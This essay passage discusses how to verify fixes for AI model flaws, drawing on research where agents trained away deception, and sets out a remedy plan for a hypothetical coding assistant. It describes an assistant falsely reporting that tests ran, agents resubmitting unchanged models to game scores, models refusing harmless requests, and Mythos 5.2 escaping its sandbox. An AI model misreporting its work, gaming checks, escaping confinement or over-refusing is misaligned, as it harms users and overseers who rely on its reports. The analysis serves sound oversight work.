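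An improved model could still behave badly. The best method for reducing deception closed 82% of the gap on the tests the agents were trying to improve, but in three-turn audits the harm score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, just over a quarter of the way to the safest score of 1. The score for hidden instructions fell further, from 8.7 to 2.1. A developer that published only the test scores would make the repair for deception look far more complete than it was.

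The repairs also lowered scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The study's capability check allowed these drops because it rejected a method only if the loss was too large to be chance, which with so few questions meant roughly 11 to 13 points. A non-inferiority test with a five-point margin would have rejected all five.

Twenty-eight human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for training methods, covering seven of the faults, and spent up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. Giving the agents a human idea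 to start from made no difference to their results.

These results make it harder for a developer to claim that a measurable flaw would take too long to fix. But they come mostly from small models, and the researchers did not check whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks. In one trial on a larger system, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples, which closed 65% of the gap in Petri audits. Anthropic's full training of the released model closed 72%.

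*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, leaving developers falsely confident. The danger is greatest where answers are hard to check. The hypothetical coding assistant's false reports are easier to detect, because the record of commands shows whether a test ran.

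### How a fix can fail

Training can remove the visible sign of a flaw without fixing it, so a developer that relies on one test may wrongly conclude that a remedy has worked. Chen and colleagues showed this by letting agents improve a model's score on a single test of resistance to hidden instructions. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test, but on two other tests of the same flaw, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model 11.9% worse on the other.

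A repair can also make another problem worse. When agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harm at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, 135 of 340 attempts made the model more likely to give dangerous help, though most of the increases were small. Only two attempts were rejected for making any of the ten harms significantly worse. Something similar may have happened with Mythos 5.2, which broke out of its sandbox less often than its predecessor but left more feasible work unfinished.

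A model can easily look safer by refusing more requests. In the same experiment, the highest-scoring attempt earned 48 points, but the researchers rejected it for refusing harmless requests too often. The best attempt that passed every check earned 22. Excessive refusal accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections. Without that check, the agents would have chosen a model that was safer partly because it was less useful.

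The same trade-off affects released products, where a safeguard can make it harder for outsiders to check the model it protects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because its safeguards blocked some of their test prompts or sent them to the weaker Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, this happened with every task.

Mowshowitz defends such safeguards in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that the practical alternative to sending 5% of requests to an older model was sending it all of them. This is a fair baseline for deciding whether to release Fable 5, but not for deciding whether its filters were good enough. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust. If that is right, many of the earlier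 blocks were unnecessary.

Some copies may never receive the fix. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models such as BLOOM and Llama 2 from their framework because a developer largely can't enforce restrictions on them. Older versions can also remain inside newer services. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it if it is about cybersecurity, and Opus 5 answers it if it is about biology. Any flaw that Anthropic fixed only in Fable 5.2 could still affect those answers.

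### A remedy plan for the coding assistant

The vendor of the coding assistant should choose a measure and a target before it writes a patch. A percentage reduction is not enough without the underlying rates, which OpenAI left out when it published a 65% cut in poor mental-health responses. The vendor might aim to cut false reports from 1 in 2,000 sessions to 1 in 20,000, which would leave 200 a day at 4 million sessions a day. If reviewers still caught 95% of those, they would miss 10 a day.

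The measurement also has to count false reports the same way before and after the patch. Suppose a detector finds 87% of false reports before the patch, but the patch changes the assistant's wording so that the detector finds only 60%. The measured rate would fall by 31% even if the assistant misreported just as often. Comparing reports with the record of commands would avoid much of this problem, because the result wouldn't depend on how the assistant phrased its claim.

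The final test needs sessions that the engineers did not use to develop the patch. The vendor could run the new version in a random 5% of one day's sessions, or about 200,000. The 95% upper bound on the rate of false reports would be below 1 in 20,000 only if the test found four or fewer. The vendor should check the result separately for payment software and long projects. It should also check for side effects, such as an assistant that avoids false claims by no longer running tests.

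A vendor that keeps trying patches until one passes may accept one that doesn't work. If a useless patch has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 useless patches passes is 64%. Agents exploited the same weakness in Chen and colleagues' study, where monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, 26 of which involved resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. A patch that passes should have to pass again on fresh sessions before the vendor counts the flaw as fixed.

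The plan also needs a deadline, because uncaught reports now waste about 1,000 hours of customers' work a day. The vendor might allow a week to install a program that blocks any claim the record of commands doesn't support, and two months to retrain the assistant. The block would contain the harm while engineers worked on the cause.

If the vendor misses a deadline or the new version fails its test, a stronger response should follow without another debate about whether the flaw matters. O'Brien and colleagues suggest low thresholds for mild responses and high ones for drastic responses, so that false alarms don't keep shutting down the service. In one of their hypothetical cases, the developer automatically suspends a model for most users when users rate more than 3% of its answers unsatisfactory.

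Customer ratings would miss most false reports, so the vendor should use the command records instead. It might alert its engineers when false reports reach 300 a day, and at 1,000 a day stop the assistant from making any claims about tests. For payment software, a single unrecoverable loss could be enough to suspend the assistant. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend deciding beforehand who has authority to act, and point to factories where any worker on the line can stop production.

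The vendor should also set a deadline for retiring old versions. If 10% of sessions stay on the old version after the new one meets its target exactly, the overall rate will be about 1 in 10,500, nearly twice the target. The vendor can move customers of its own service to the new version, but it may need the cooperation of companies that have built the assistant into their products. Its contracts with those companies should give it the power to require the move in advance of any need for it.

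None of this repairs the work that customers have already accepted. In a year at the old rate, the assistant would have made 730,000 false reports. Searching the logs with the 87% detector would find about 635,000 of them and miss about 95,000. The vendor should therefore tell all its customers which versions and dates were affected, and send each customer it knows was affected a list of the tests that never ran. Under the approach of O'Brien and colleagues, it would contact safety-critical customers first, which here would include hospitals and banks.

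The vendor could offer to rerun the missing tests at its own expense and compensate customers for losses it can trace. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to work out the cost of refunds before release, so that the expense does not deter them from restricting a dangerous model. The vendor should also track how many affected projects have been retested.
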